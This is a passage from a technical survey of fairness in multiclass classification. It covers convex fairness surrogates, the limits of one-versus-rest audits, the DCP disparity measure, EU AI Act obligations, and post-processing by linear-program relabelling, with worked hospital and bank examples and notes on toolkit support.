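Researchers have mostly studied the discrepancy with two labels and two groups. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that the covariance doesn't depend on the classifier's intercept, the constant it adds to every score. Adding 1.5 to all six distances in the bank example leaves the covariance at zero but changes which group is favored, because the bank now approves all of group a and two thirds of group b. With K labels, adding a constant to any one label's score also leaves the covariance unchanged, although it strongly affects how often the classifier predicts each label.

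They also trained classifiers with the tolerance set to zero and measured the actual gaps on new data. The linear models draw straight boundaries, and the flexible ones can draw curved ones. Adult and Dutch are census datasets, and the task in CelebA is to use other descriptions of a photo to predict whether the celebrity in it is smiling. The groups are men and women throughout.

| Data and model | Rate gap, unconstrained | Mean score gap, constrained | Rate gap, constrained |
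|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dutch, linear | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dutch, flexible | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| CelebA, linear | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| CelebA, flexible | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The classifiers in nearly every row satisfied the constraint on distance to the decision boundary, but the gap in rates shrank substantially only for the linear models on Adult and Dutch. The perfect result on Adult means little, because that classifier gave everyone the same label.

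Lohaus and colleagues attribute the flexible models' failure to their freedom to change the scores of a few selected people. Moving those people far from the boundary corrects the mean with little loss of accuracy but barely changes the rate. The journal version of *Fairness Constraints*, however, had reported that linear and curved boundaries gave very similar results on Adult and Bank. Regularization, which penalizes complex models, might explain the difference. Tightening the fairness constraint reduced the gap when Lohaus and colleagues regularized strongly but had no effect when they regularized weakly.

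Zafar and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly, but they had already conceded much of this in 2019. They listed small groups and outliers as reasons the covariance could be zero even when the rates differ, and said they had observed the link between covariance and rates only empirically. They suggested removing outliers before training. That may be difficult, because Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* that 7.6% of people in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS were unusually far from the boundary, almost all of them on the positive side.

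### Getting closer to the actual rates

Yao and colleagues instead pass the distance through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Anyone far on the approved side then counts as about 1, no matter how far, so the group's average is close to its approval rate. This produced smaller gaps than the plain distance, with comparable accuracy. The natural version for K labels would sharpen the predicted probabilities so that the top label gets nearly all the weight, then average each label's probability. But the constraint is then no longer convex, and the steeper the curve, the more it resembles the original step. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) accepts the loss of convexity and reports that rescaling such curves brings the actual disparity much closer to the imposed limit.

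Keeping the problem convex while guaranteeing a maximum gap is harder. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) does both by using a separate convex constraint for each direction of the gap. On one artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both constraints for any symmetric limit up to 1.13. A gap between two rates can never exceed 1, so any symmetric limit that a classifier could meet on that dataset guaranteed nothing.

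Their own method, SearchFair, adds a convex fairness penalty to the objective and adjusts its weight. The classifier favors one group when the weight is low and the other when it is high. Under fairly mild conditions, the actual gap changes continuously with the weight, so a binary search finds a weight where the gap is approximately zero. On CelebA with a linear model, SearchFair cut the gap from 0.25 to 0.02 and raised the error rate from 16% to 19%. But the search requires a single gap that changes sign. With K labels and G groups, (K − 1)(G − 1) independent gaps have to reach zero together, and adjusting a single weight generally can't achieve that.

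A simpler safeguard is to train with the convex constraint but choose among the trained models by their actual rates. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) did this for error rates. It penalized the gap in mean distance within each true label, trained models with different penalty weights, and kept the one with the best combination of accuracy and actual error gaps. Lohaus and colleagues found that a similar selection step made the covariance method about as fair as SearchFair on most of their datasets, though it still failed for the linear model on CelebA. They object that one can no longer tell whether the constraint or the selection produced the fairness. That matters for judging the constraint, but less to a bank that only needs a fair classifier. Selection extends to any number of labels and groups, provided every group is large enough for the engineer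 to measure its rates.

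## Measuring one label against the rest or the whole table of errors

Most software for checking fairness assumes two labels. The simplest way to handle more is one-versus-rest, which compares each label with all the others combined. For example, an engineer whose labels are "urgent", "routine" and "no care needed" can merge the last two into "not urgent", then measure the gap between groups as if the classifier had only answered yes or no. Repeating this for each of K labels gives K two-label problems.

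Grazioso and colleagues tested how much it distorts an audit, using two datasets with three labels each. The usual Adult labels are low and high income, so they split the low earners by education. That gave 39% low earners with less education, 36% low earners with more education and 25% high earners. They also removed the education columns, which would have revealed the label. The other dataset describes undergraduates, of whom 32% dropped out, 18% were still enrolled and 50% graduated. They grouped people by sex and race in Adult, by gender and international status in the student data, and by combinations of the two attributes in each dataset.

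The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Grazioso and colleagues cut each dataset into ten parts, or folds, trained on nine, measured disparities on the tenth, and averaged the results over all ten rotations. They compared three scores:

- Native: train on all three labels and take the largest gap across every label and every pair of groups.
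- Binarized after prediction: keep the same predictions, but merge two of the labels before measuring the gap.
- Binarized before training: merge two of the labels in the data and train a new two-label forest.

For demographic parity by sex in Adult, the native score was 0.32. Binarizing after prediction gave 0.05 for low earners with less education, 0.32 for low earners with more education and 0.27 for high earners. Binarizing before training gave 0.02, 0.34 and 0.26 for the same three labels. An auditor who checked only the first label would have missed nearly all the disparity. Across all the study's criteria and groups, one-versus-rest usually understated the native score, by up to 0.44, and sometimes overstated it, by up to 0.16. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that one-versus-rest is an unreliable basis for auditing.

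### How much of the gap is there by definition

For demographic parity, much of this result follows from the definitions. Let D_k be the largest gap between any two groups in how often they receive label k. One-versus-rest for label k measures D_k, and the native score is

max(D_1, D_2, …, D_K)

On the same predictions, the native score therefore equals the largest of the K one-versus-rest scores. The other scores are lower only because another label has a larger disparity. An auditor who computes all K scores and reports the largest gets the same result as the native score.

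The published results for demographic parity fit this. The labels are in the order given above, and the one-versus-rest scores use the three-label forest's own predictions.

| Data and groups | First label | Second label | Third label | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Adult, race | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Adult, sex and race | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
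| Students, gender | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Students, international | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Students, gender and international | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The native score is sometimes higher than all three others because of how the gaps are averaged. Grazioso and colleagues find the largest gap in each fold and then average those gaps, whereas each one-versus-rest score averages a single label's gap across all the folds. Suppose two labels have gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 in one fold, and 0.3 and 0.1 in the next. Each label's gap averages 0.2, but the largest gap in each fold averages 0.3.

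This matters most for small groups, where chance largely determines which label has the biggest gap in a given fold. International men are 0.68% of the 4,424 students, or about 30 people, so each fold has about three. Both ways of averaging exaggerate disparities in such small samples, and the native score exaggerates them more. The 0.48 in the last row is therefore probably further from the true disparity than the 0.41.

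The same argument applies to two other criteria in the study. Conditional demographic parity compares groups only within a subset, such as students who moved away from home. Predictive parity requires equal precision, the share of people given a label who truly have it. The largest understatement, 0.44, was for conditional demographic parity on the "enrolled" label, in a run with synthetic training examples added for rare groups. The native score was 0.78, while a separately trained two-label forest gave 0.34. Checking all three labels on the original forest's predictions gives 0.67, which is 0.11 below the native score.

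Binarizing the labels before training produces a different classifier, so its score can differ from the native score even if both are measured correctly. The overstatement of 0.16 for equal accuracy across the four combined groups of students is an example. A forest trained only to separate "enrolled" from everything else correctly classified 42% of enrolled students and 92% of the others. Its accuracy differed between groups by up to 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the three-label forest. When Grazioso and colleagues instead merged the labels in the three-label forest's predictions, the gap was 0.28, so most of the overstatement came from training another classifier.

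Merging labels after prediction can also overstate an accuracy gap. For high earners in the Adult dataset, merging raised the measured gap between men and women from 0.04 to 0.12, because confusing the two low-income labels no longer counted as a mistake.

### Which wrong label people receive

The case against one-versus-rest is stronger for equalized odds. For each label, the method compares recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of people with any other true label who wrongly receive that one. With more than two labels, the false positive rate combines people with several different true labels.

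Suppose that each true label covers a third of the patients in both groups, and that the hospital labels 80% of the patients correctly in every cell. The remaining 20% receive these labels:

| True label | Wrong label in group a | Wrong label in group b |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Routine | No care needed |
| Routine | No care needed | Urgent |
| No care needed | Urgent | Routine |

Every label has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so the gap between groups is zero in all three one-versus-rest checks. The groups also match on demographic parity, precision and overall accuracy. Yet the hospital sends home a fifth of the urgent patients in group b and none of those in group a. Taking the largest of the three gaps doesn't reveal this difference, because all three are zero.

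Merging can also create a false alarm. Suppose that in both groups, the hospital wrongly labels 20% of routine patients and no healthy patients "urgent." If half of the non-urgent patients in group a are routine cases, but only a tenth in group b, the false positive rates for "urgent" are 10% and 2%. One-versus-rest shows a violation of equalized odds even though patients with the same true label are equally likely to be labeled "urgent" in both groups.

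It is hard to tell from the experiments how often this happens. For sex in Adult, the largest one-versus-rest score for equalized odds matched the native score of 0.33. For the combined groups of students, after the researchers added synthetic training examples, the one-versus-rest scores were between 0.50 and 0.66 and the native score was 0.90. Grazioso and colleagues treat 0.90 as the true disparity, but a classifier that treated all four groups alike could easily produce a gap close to 1. With three international men in a fold, there is about one for each true label, so the measured recall for that group is often either zero or 100%.

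They split equalized odds into two conditions to locate a disparity within the confusion matrix. Diagonal equality requires equal recall across groups for each label, while off-diagonal equality requires equal rates across groups for each of the K(K − 1) possible mistakes. The hospital above has a diagonal gap of zero and an off-diagonal gap of 0.20.

If off-diagonal equality holds exactly, equalized odds does too. The rates in each row add up to one, so if each kind of mistake is equally common across groups, recall must also be equal. When the gaps are not zero, small differences in each kind of mistake can add up to a large difference in recall, so an auditor should report the gaps in both error rates and recall.

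### When demographic parity and equalized odds can coexist

Grazioso and colleagues worked out exactly when a useful classifier with more than two labels can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds even though the groups' true labels differ. Let M be the confusion matrix as proportions, with a row for each true label, and let p_a be the row vector of true-label shares in group a. Under equalized odds, every group has the same M, so the rates at which group a receives each label are p_a M. Demographic parity then requires

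(p_a − p_b) M = 0, for every two groups a and b

If the groups' true labels differ, p_a − p_b is not zero, so the rows of M cannot all be linearly independent. The rank of M, which is the number of independent rows, is therefore at most K − 1. If the rank is 1, every row is the same and the predictions contain no information about the true label. A classifier that satisfies both criteria and is still of some use must have

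2 ≤ rank(M) ≤ K − 1

No matrix can meet this condition when K is two.

The simplest case is a classifier that cannot distinguish two of the labels at all, but the condition also allows less obvious ones. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into three credit tiers:

| True tier | Labelled low | Labelled middle | Labelled high | Share of group a | Share of group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
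| Middle | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| High | 0% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The bank labels 40% of each group "low", 20% "middle" and 40% "high", and applicants in the same true tier have the same chance of getting each label in both groups. Both conditions can hold because the middle tier's row in the table is the average of the other two rows, so replacing middle-tier applicants with equal numbers from the top and bottom tiers doesn't change how many applicants get each label. But the bank correctly labels only 20% of middle-tier applicants.

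If a classifier's recall is above 50% for every label, each diagonal entry of M is larger than the rest of its row combined, and a matrix with this property always has rank K. Such a classifier therefore can't satisfy both criteria when the groups' true labels differ. Grazioso and colleagues also expect classifiers to satisfy both very rarely in practice, because M changes with every training run while the groups' true labels stay the same.

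### One number for the whole table

The native score is the largest gap in the table. Grazioso and colleagues base this choice on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a system by how it treats the worst-off. Other tools average the gaps. Holistic AI's *Multi-Class Classification*, the documentation for a fairness toolkit, defines the demographic parity score as the mean absolute difference between two groups' rates and counts values below 0.1 as fair. By that description, race in Adult scores about 0.097 and passes, although the largest gap is 0.15.

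The problem gets worse as the number of labels, K, grows. The absolute differences between two groups' rates add up to at most 2, so their average over the K labels is at most 2/K. With more than 20 labels, the average is always below 0.1, so every classifier passes, even one that labels all women "nurse" and all men "surgeon".

*Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025) instead expresses the deviation from equalized odds as a share of the population. A baseline that satisfies equalized odds gives people with the same true label the same chance of each prediction, whatever their group. Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP) is the smallest share of people whose treatment must differ from some such baseline to produce the confusion matrices the auditor observes.

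Take the people in one group with one true label. Let r be their row of the confusion matrix and b the baseline's row for that label. The measure splits r into two parts:

r = (1 − η) b + η n

Here η is the share of these people treated differently from the baseline, and n is the distribution of labels those people receive. The entries of n cannot be negative, so the smallest possible η is

η = 1 − the smallest value of r_k / b_k, over all labels k with b_k > 0

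DCP is the sum of every cell's η, weighted by the cell's share of the population, using the baseline that makes this sum smallest. It is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

In the hospital with different mistakes for each group, 80% of urgent patients in both groups are labelled "urgent". The other 20% are labelled "routine" in group a and "no care needed" in group b. If the baseline labelled any urgent patients "routine", the ratio r_k / b_k for that label would be zero in group b, and all of group b's urgent patients would count as treated differently. Labelling any of them "no care needed" would have the same effect in group a. The best baseline therefore labels every urgent patient correctly, so 20% of the urgent patients in each group count as treated differently. The same reasoning applies to the other true labels, so DCP is 20%, although the one-versus-rest comparison showed no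 difference between the groups.

With two labels, an auditor can calculate DCP exactly by trying a short list of baselines. With more labels the problem is not convex, and Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient exact method, so they calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they take each true label, solve a two-label problem for each predicted label and keep the largest result. In the hospital example the lower bound is 10%, half the true value, because each two-label problem covers only one kind of mistake.

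Any baseline gives an upper bound. To find a good one, they merge all but one of the predicted labels, separate them again one by one, and improve the baseline with a series of linear programs. Merging predicted labels can hide a disparity but cannot increase DCP.

They tested the bounds on American census data, using classifiers that predicted attributes with three to ten values and grouping people by the state where they work. The bounds almost met for some decision trees, such as one with three labels, where they were 3.24% and 3.25%. For a tree with eight labels they were 8.3% and 23.6%, too far apart to be very informative. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label each person based on the most similar people in the training data, the upper bound was between 1.2 and 2.6 times the lower one. On data from about 3.8 million American births, grouped by the mother's race, a decision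 tree that predicted one of five types of delivery had a DCP between 0.65% and 1.12%.

A share of the population is easy to understand, but it gives small groups and rare outcomes little weight. If a classifier treated every international man in the student data differently, that would add at most 0.68 percentage points to DCP. Misdiagnosing a rare disease twice as often in one group generally wouldn't produce a high value either, though Sabato and colleagues say it would in an earlier version of the work, *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (2022). For example, if the false diagnosis rate among healthy people is 0.1% in one group and 0.2% in another of equal size, DCP is only about 0.05%.

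They also say that an error in the estimated rates causes at most an equal error in DCP, which isn't true for small groups. Suppose a hospital wrongly labels 1% of healthy patients "urgent" in every group, but the data happen to contain no such mistake in a group that makes up 1% of healthy patients. The estimates are then wrong about one healthy patient in 10,000, but DCP comes out at about 1% of healthy patients when it should be zero.

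### Auditing without the confusion matrices

An outside auditor often can't obtain confusion matrices. For example, a health insurer might publish how many people in each state it flags as at risk of diabetes, but not who they are. If official statistics show how common diabetes is in each state, the auditor knows the true-label shares p_a and the predicted-label shares q_a for every group. The unknown confusion matrix M_a must satisfy

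p_a M_a = q_a

Equalized odds requires one M to satisfy this for every group. If no M does, the classifier violates equalized odds, and the auditor has shown the violation without seeing any individual decisions.

The 2022 version includes an example with two regions of equal size. In the left region, 30% of people have the condition and the classifier flags 50%. In the right region, both figures are 70%. Under equalized odds, the true positive rate must be 85% and the false positive rate 35%, so 25% of all predictions are wrong. The published figures are consistent with an error rate as low as 10%, but only if the classifier violates equalized odds, so a company that claimed both equalized odds and 10% error would be wrong about one of them.

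A shared matrix has K(K − 1) unknown entries, and each group supplies K − 1 equations. With more than K groups, there are more equations than unknowns, so a classifier that violates equalized odds will usually have figures that no shared matrix can fit.

When no shared matrix exists, Sabato and colleagues look for the lowest DCP consistent with the published shares. This best case can be far below the actual value, so a low result is not evidence of fairness. For the births classifier, they obtained 0.12% by the mother's race, compared with a range of 0.65% to 1.12% from the confusion matrices. By the source of payment, they obtained 0.05%, when the actual value was between 1.74% and 1.89%. The search may also return a value above the true minimum, so an auditor who wants to prove a violation should use the separate lower bound.

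### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for possible biases, but it doesn't specify which set of labels or which metric to use. The wording, which Davenport reproduces in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, covers biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, a provider could formally meet the requirement with a two-label assessment. The provider could report a gap between men and women of 0.05 or 0.32 from the same Adult predictions, depending on which label it set against the rest.

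They recommend that providers document their choice of metric, and note that the Act already requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data measure. The choice could also affect court cases, because statistical disparities can shift the burden of proof to the defendant under EU discrimination law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

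## Relabelling predictions with a linear program

A bank that knows each group's confusion matrix can use it to correct its decisions as well as to audit them. The group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues require a score for every applicant, but their paper also gives a method for a bank that has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. The bank overturns some decisions at random and solves a small linear program to choose the rates for each group. In a linear program, both the quantity to minimize and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so standard software finds the best solution quickly.

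### Random flips with two labels

Let s_a be the probability that the bank approves an applicant in group a whom the classifier approved, and t_a the probability that it approves one whom the classifier refused. If TPR_a and FPR_a are the classifier's approval rates for repayers and defaulters, the new rates are

new TPR_a = s_a × TPR_a + t_a × (1 − TPR_a)

new FPR_a = s_a × FPR_a + t_a × (1 − FPR_a)

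With two groups, the linear program has four unknown probabilities. It chooses them to minimize the expected loss from mistakes, with the constraints that each of the two new rates is equal across groups and each probability is between 0 and 1.

The invented bank approves 80% of repayers in both groups, but 30% of defaulters in group a and 20% in group b. If all mistakes count equally, the best solution leaves group a's decisions unchanged. In group b, the bank refuses one in 30 of the approved applicants at random and approves two in 15 of the refused ones. It still approves 80% of group b's repayers, but now also 30% of its defaulters, so equalized odds holds. The expected number of mistakes among the 200 applicants rises from 42 to 47, and all five extra mistakes are loans to defaulters in group b.

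### One table of probabilities per group

Putzel and Lee extend the method to K labels and G groups. Each group a gets a K × K table R_a, in which R_a(k, j) is the probability that a person whom the classifier labelled k receives label j instead. That makes GK² unknowns: 18 for three labels and two groups, and 1,568 for the 28 occupations and two genders in BiasBios. The entries must satisfy

R_a(k, j) ≥ 0, and Σ_j R_a(k, j) = 1 for every group a and predicted label k

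If M_a is the group's original confusion matrix as proportions, with a row for each true label, the new matrix is the product M_a R_a. This step holds for any classifier, because the random draw depends only on the group and the predicted label, although Putzel and Lee say it requires a reasonably good classifier.

The objective is the expected cost of mistakes:

minimize Σ_a Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} P(A = a, Y = i) × (M_a R_a)(i, j) × ℓ(i, j, a)

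Here ℓ(i, j, a) is the loss for giving label j to someone in group a whose true label is i. Setting the loss to 1 for every error minimizes the overall error rate, which Putzel and Lee call the unweighted objective. Their weighted objective sets the loss to 1/P(A = a, Y = i), which maximizes average recall by counting every combination of group and true label equally, however few people it contains.

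Each fairness criterion adds G − 1 equalities. For equalized odds they are

M_1 R_1 = M_2 R_2 = … = M_G R_G

The other criteria equate less:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds ("term-by-term") | M_a R_a |
| Classwise equalized odds | the diagonals of M_a R_a and of V_a R_a |
| Equal recall | the diagonal of M_a R_a |
| Demographic parity | q_a R_a |

The vector q_a contains the shares of group a that originally received each label. Row k of V_a contains the original prediction rates for people in group a whose true label is not k, so the diagonal of V_a R_a contains the false positive rates. The classwise criterion therefore equates the same rates as a one-versus-rest audit and, like that audit, does not account for which wrong label people receive.

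Under equalized odds, all groups must have the same matrix W after relabelling. If every M_a has an inverse, W determines all the relabelling tables, since R_a = M_a⁻¹W. The program's only free variables are then the K(K − 1) free entries of W, however many groups there are. But W is feasible only if no R_a has a negative entry, so adding a group can shrink the set of feasible matrices but not enlarge it.

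### A worked example with three labels

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with each true label in each of two groups, and its classifier labels them as follows:

| True label | Group a: urgent | Group a: routine | Group a: no care needed | Group b: urgent | Group b: routine | Group b: no care needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Routine | 15 | 60 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
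| No care needed | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

With equalized odds and equal costs, the program leaves group a unchanged. In group b it keeps 75% of the "urgent" labels and changes the other 25% to "no care needed", at random:

| Original label in group b | New: urgent | New: routine | New: no care needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Routine | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No care needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

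Of the 80 urgent patients whom the classifier recognized in group b, 60 keep the label and 20 go home. The confusion matrices afterwards are:

| True label | Group a: urgent | Group a: routine | Group a: no care needed | Group b: urgent | Group b: routine | Group b: no care needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Routine | 15 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| No care needed | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

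No other solution does better. Relabelling group b in this way reproduces group a's matrix, so group b can match any matrix that group a can reach. The program therefore only has to find the best table for group a. That table leaves group a's labels unchanged, because most patients who receive each label truly have it. The number of correct labels in group b falls from 220 to 200 out of 300.

A hospital would presumably object to sending urgent patients home at random, and it can give that mistake more weight. But if it weights it four times as heavily as any other mistake, the program changes every "no care needed" to "routine" in both groups. The hospital then sends nobody home, not even the 160 healthy patients whom the classifier had labelled correctly.

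The hospital also has to draw the new labels at random. If it gave each patient the most probable new label, every "urgent" patient in group b would remain "urgent", and the original disparity would return. Putzel and Lee warn that this can happen.

### Simulated data

Putzel and Lee simulated 117 datasets of 1,000 people with three labels, 27 with two groups and 90 with three. They varied how rare some labels and groups were, and how much worse the original classifier did on minority groups, from a gap of 10% in recall to predictions near chance. They ran the program on each dataset with each combination of the two objectives and four criteria, for a total of 936 runs. They then used regression to estimate how each factor changed accuracy and average recall.

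Severe bias in the classifier was the most damaging factor. With three groups, predictions near chance for one minority lowered accuracy by 18% and recall by 16% relative to a mild bias. Two rare labels lowered recall by another 18% but raised accuracy by 7%, because a classifier can be accurate by mostly predicting the common label. Small groups mattered less, reducing accuracy by up to 7% and recall by 1 or 2%. Enforcing fairness also reduced performance more with three groups than with two, and Putzel and Lee expect the trend to continue.

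With the unweighted objective, 30% of the solutions left at least one label unused. The weighted objective cut this to 0.2%, raised recall by 12% and lowered accuracy by 11%. The unweighted objective can favour dropping a rare label. If only a few patients are urgent, most of those the classifier labels "urgent" may be routine cases, and relabelling them all as "routine" then reduces the number of mistakes. The weighted objective gives every cell equal weight, which removes most of this advantage.

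The classwise criterion was surprisingly expensive. With three groups, accuracy was 8% lower than under term-by-term equalized odds, which looks stricter. A likely explanation is that classwise equality has a hidden condition. The rates at which a group receives the K labels must add up to one, so if two groups have the same recall and false positive rate for every label, then

Σ_k (p_a(k) − p_b(k)) × (recall for k − false positive rate for k) = 0

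where p_a(k) is the share of group a whose true label is k. With two labels this always holds. With three it restricts the classifier whenever the groups' true labels differ, and it is just as strict when they differ by a few people as when they differ by many. Two groups bring one such condition and three groups usually bring two. That fits the results, since the classwise criterion cost only about 2% more than term-by-term equalized odds with two groups.

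### Real data and new people

In their experiments on real data, Putzel and Lee trained random forests on four datasets with two groups each. The forests predicted whether law graduates passed the bar exam at the first attempt, at the second or not at all; how recently people had used cannabis; people's weight category; and the severity of Parkinson's disease. They then imposed term-by-term equalized odds with the weighted objective. They first fitted the relabelling tables and measured the results on the same people. Then they fitted the tables on 80% of the people and measured the results on the other 20%, rotating until everyone had been in the test set.

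| Data | Labels | People | Average per cell | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, same people | Accuracy after, new people | Disparity before | Disparity after, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 3 | 22,406 | 3,734 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's | 3 | 5,875 | 979 | 93% | 91% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis | 3 | 1,885 | 314 | 74% | 71% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
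| Weight | 5 | 1,490 | 149 | 78% | 73% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Disparity is the average difference between the two groups' confusion matrices. In all four datasets, it fell to zero on the people used for fitting, as the constraints require. On new people, it fell only in the bar exam data, and it more than doubled in the cannabis data. Putzel and Lee conclude that the method works when there are many people relative to the number of labels and groups. In their slides, *Blackbox Multiclass Fairness* (2022), they add that it otherwise fails on new data.

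The mechanism is plausible because the program equates estimated rates exactly, including their errors, which are large in cells with few examples. Hardt and colleagues had set sampling error aside because, with two labels and two groups, the data reduce to eight numbers that a large sample estimates accurately. With K labels and G groups there are GK² such numbers, or 200 for five labels and eight groups.

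However, the one success is weaker evidence than it appears. The forest's average recall on the bar exam was only 36% before the correction and 33% afterwards on new people. With three labels, a classifier that ignores the applicants, for instance by predicting that everyone passes at the first attempt, would also get 33%. The groups were treated alike largely because the predictions had stopped distinguishing between people who pass and people who fail. So no experiment on a large dataset produced predictions that were both fair and informative for new people.

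The reported 32-point fall in accuracy on the weight data is also too large for sampling error alone. The tables can only map five predicted labels to five new ones in each of two groups. By a standard statistical bound, the accuracy of any such tables on new people should be within about 9 points of their accuracy on the 1,192 people used for fitting, with 95% probability. Unless the program already did much worse on those 1,192 people than on the full dataset, something else probably went wrong, such as test sets that didn't resemble the training data.

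An independent test also found large losses of accuracy. Jasnovidov and Tarasova (2023), in *Fair Multiclass Classification for a Black-Box Classifier*, applied the method to three datasets with three labels and two groups. Accuracy fell from 83% to 73% on COMPAS, from 94% to 76% on a loan dataset and from 84% to 66% when predicting law students' grades. The largest gap in precision between groups shrank on COMPAS and the law data but grew from 0.56 to 0.76 on the loans. Precision is a somewhat unfair test of the method, since none of Putzel and Lee's four criteria concerns it, but that objection doesn't apply to the loss of accuracy. Jasnovidov and Tarasova's own linear program, which uses the classifier's scores, lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy on the same data.

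### Objections to random relabelling

The predicted label leaves out information that the bank may already have, such as each applicant's score. Suppose the bank approved 50 applicants in group b, 40 of whom would repay, and must now refuse 10 of the 50. If it chooses the 10 at random, about 8 of them would have repaid. If it refuses the 10 with the lowest scores, perhaps only 5 would have. Woodworth (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that correcting a classifier after training can be far from optimal, and concluded that fairness has to be part of the learning process. Putzel and Lee accept this for classifiers that are not already close to optimal, and suggest combining relabelling with changes to the data or the training.

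Another objection is that the lottery ignores differences between individuals. In the worked example, a patient in group b with an obvious heart attack has the same 25% chance of being sent home as a borderline case. Using scores only partly fixes this if the bank still flips a coin for applicants between two thresholds. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with American credit scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has. Small and colleagues replace the flat 50% with a probability curve that rises with the score. This preserves equalized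 odds, but it requires scores and handles only two labels.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that the worse-off group gains nothing and the other group loses, so both would accept the original classifier. The two worked examples illustrate this. The objection is strong if the classifier's accuracy is all that matters to people. It is weaker when groups compete for a fixed number of places, because a place that one group loses can go to the other. Giving the bank a reason to improve its predictions for the worse-off group may also have some value, which is how Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds.

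Randomized rules can make fewer errors than fixed rules under the same fairness constraint. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a two-label example where the only fixed rules that satisfy demographic parity are to approve everybody or nobody. Both are wrong half the time, while a randomized rule that also satisfies parity is wrong three eighths of the time. A bank could randomize once and keep the result, so an applicant who reapplies gets the same answer. But similar people may still get different answers. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies ways to make randomized decisions fixed while avoiding this problem, again for two labels.

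### What the software supports

Holistic AI's toolkit is the only one of three widely available toolkits that offers this linear program for more than two labels. Its *Linear Program Method for Multiclass* describes the tool LPDebiaserMulticlass, which follows Putzel and Lee and in theory accepts any number of labels and groups. However, the library's tutorial uses only two groups.

That tutorial, *Bias Mitigation in US Crime Data*, predicts whether 123 American communities have low, medium or high rates of violent crime, and compares mostly white communities with the rest. After relabelling for equal recall, all eight disparity scores and the accuracy of 64% were identical to those of the uncorrected model. The accompanying text nevertheless reports that post-processing reduced bias and significantly lowered accuracy. Nothing changed probably because the tutorial fits the relabelling tables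 to the model's predictions on the data it was trained on. With 98 training communities and 125 features, the model can probably label almost all of those communities correctly, which leaves no disparity to remove. Putzel and Lee avoided this by using each tree in the forest only to make predictions for people it had not been trained on.

AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, implements the two-label program with four unknowns. The code in *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) requires a two-label dataset and compares one "privileged" group with one "unprivileged" group. It shuffles the people who received each label and flips the labels of a fixed fraction of them, rounded down to a whole number. If a bank submits applicants one at a time, any fraction below one rounds down to zero, so the original decisions stand.

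Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft, had one post-processing method in 2025, based on the score thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. The method handles many groups but only two output labels. An example in the user guide predicts hospital readmission for six racial categories under equalized odds. The model is most accurate for Asian patients, so the corrected rule ignores their scores 44.5% of the time and instead predicts readmission with a probability of 51.1%. The rule ignores white patients' scores 7.1% of the time. The guide describes this as "leveling down" and cautions that separate rules for each group might count as disparate treatment under American law or direct discrimination under EU law. The same legal question applies to Putzel and Lee's tables, since they also use a person's group to assign labels.

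## Training against every constraint at once

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) imposes the constraints during training, whereas relabelling can only rearrange the predictions of a finished classifier. Its method works with the actual approval rates, unlike the distance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. It replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary weighted ones. This replacement, called a reduction, allows the method to use any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each training example.

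### One price per constraint

With two labels and a tolerance ε, demographic parity gives two inequalities for each group a:

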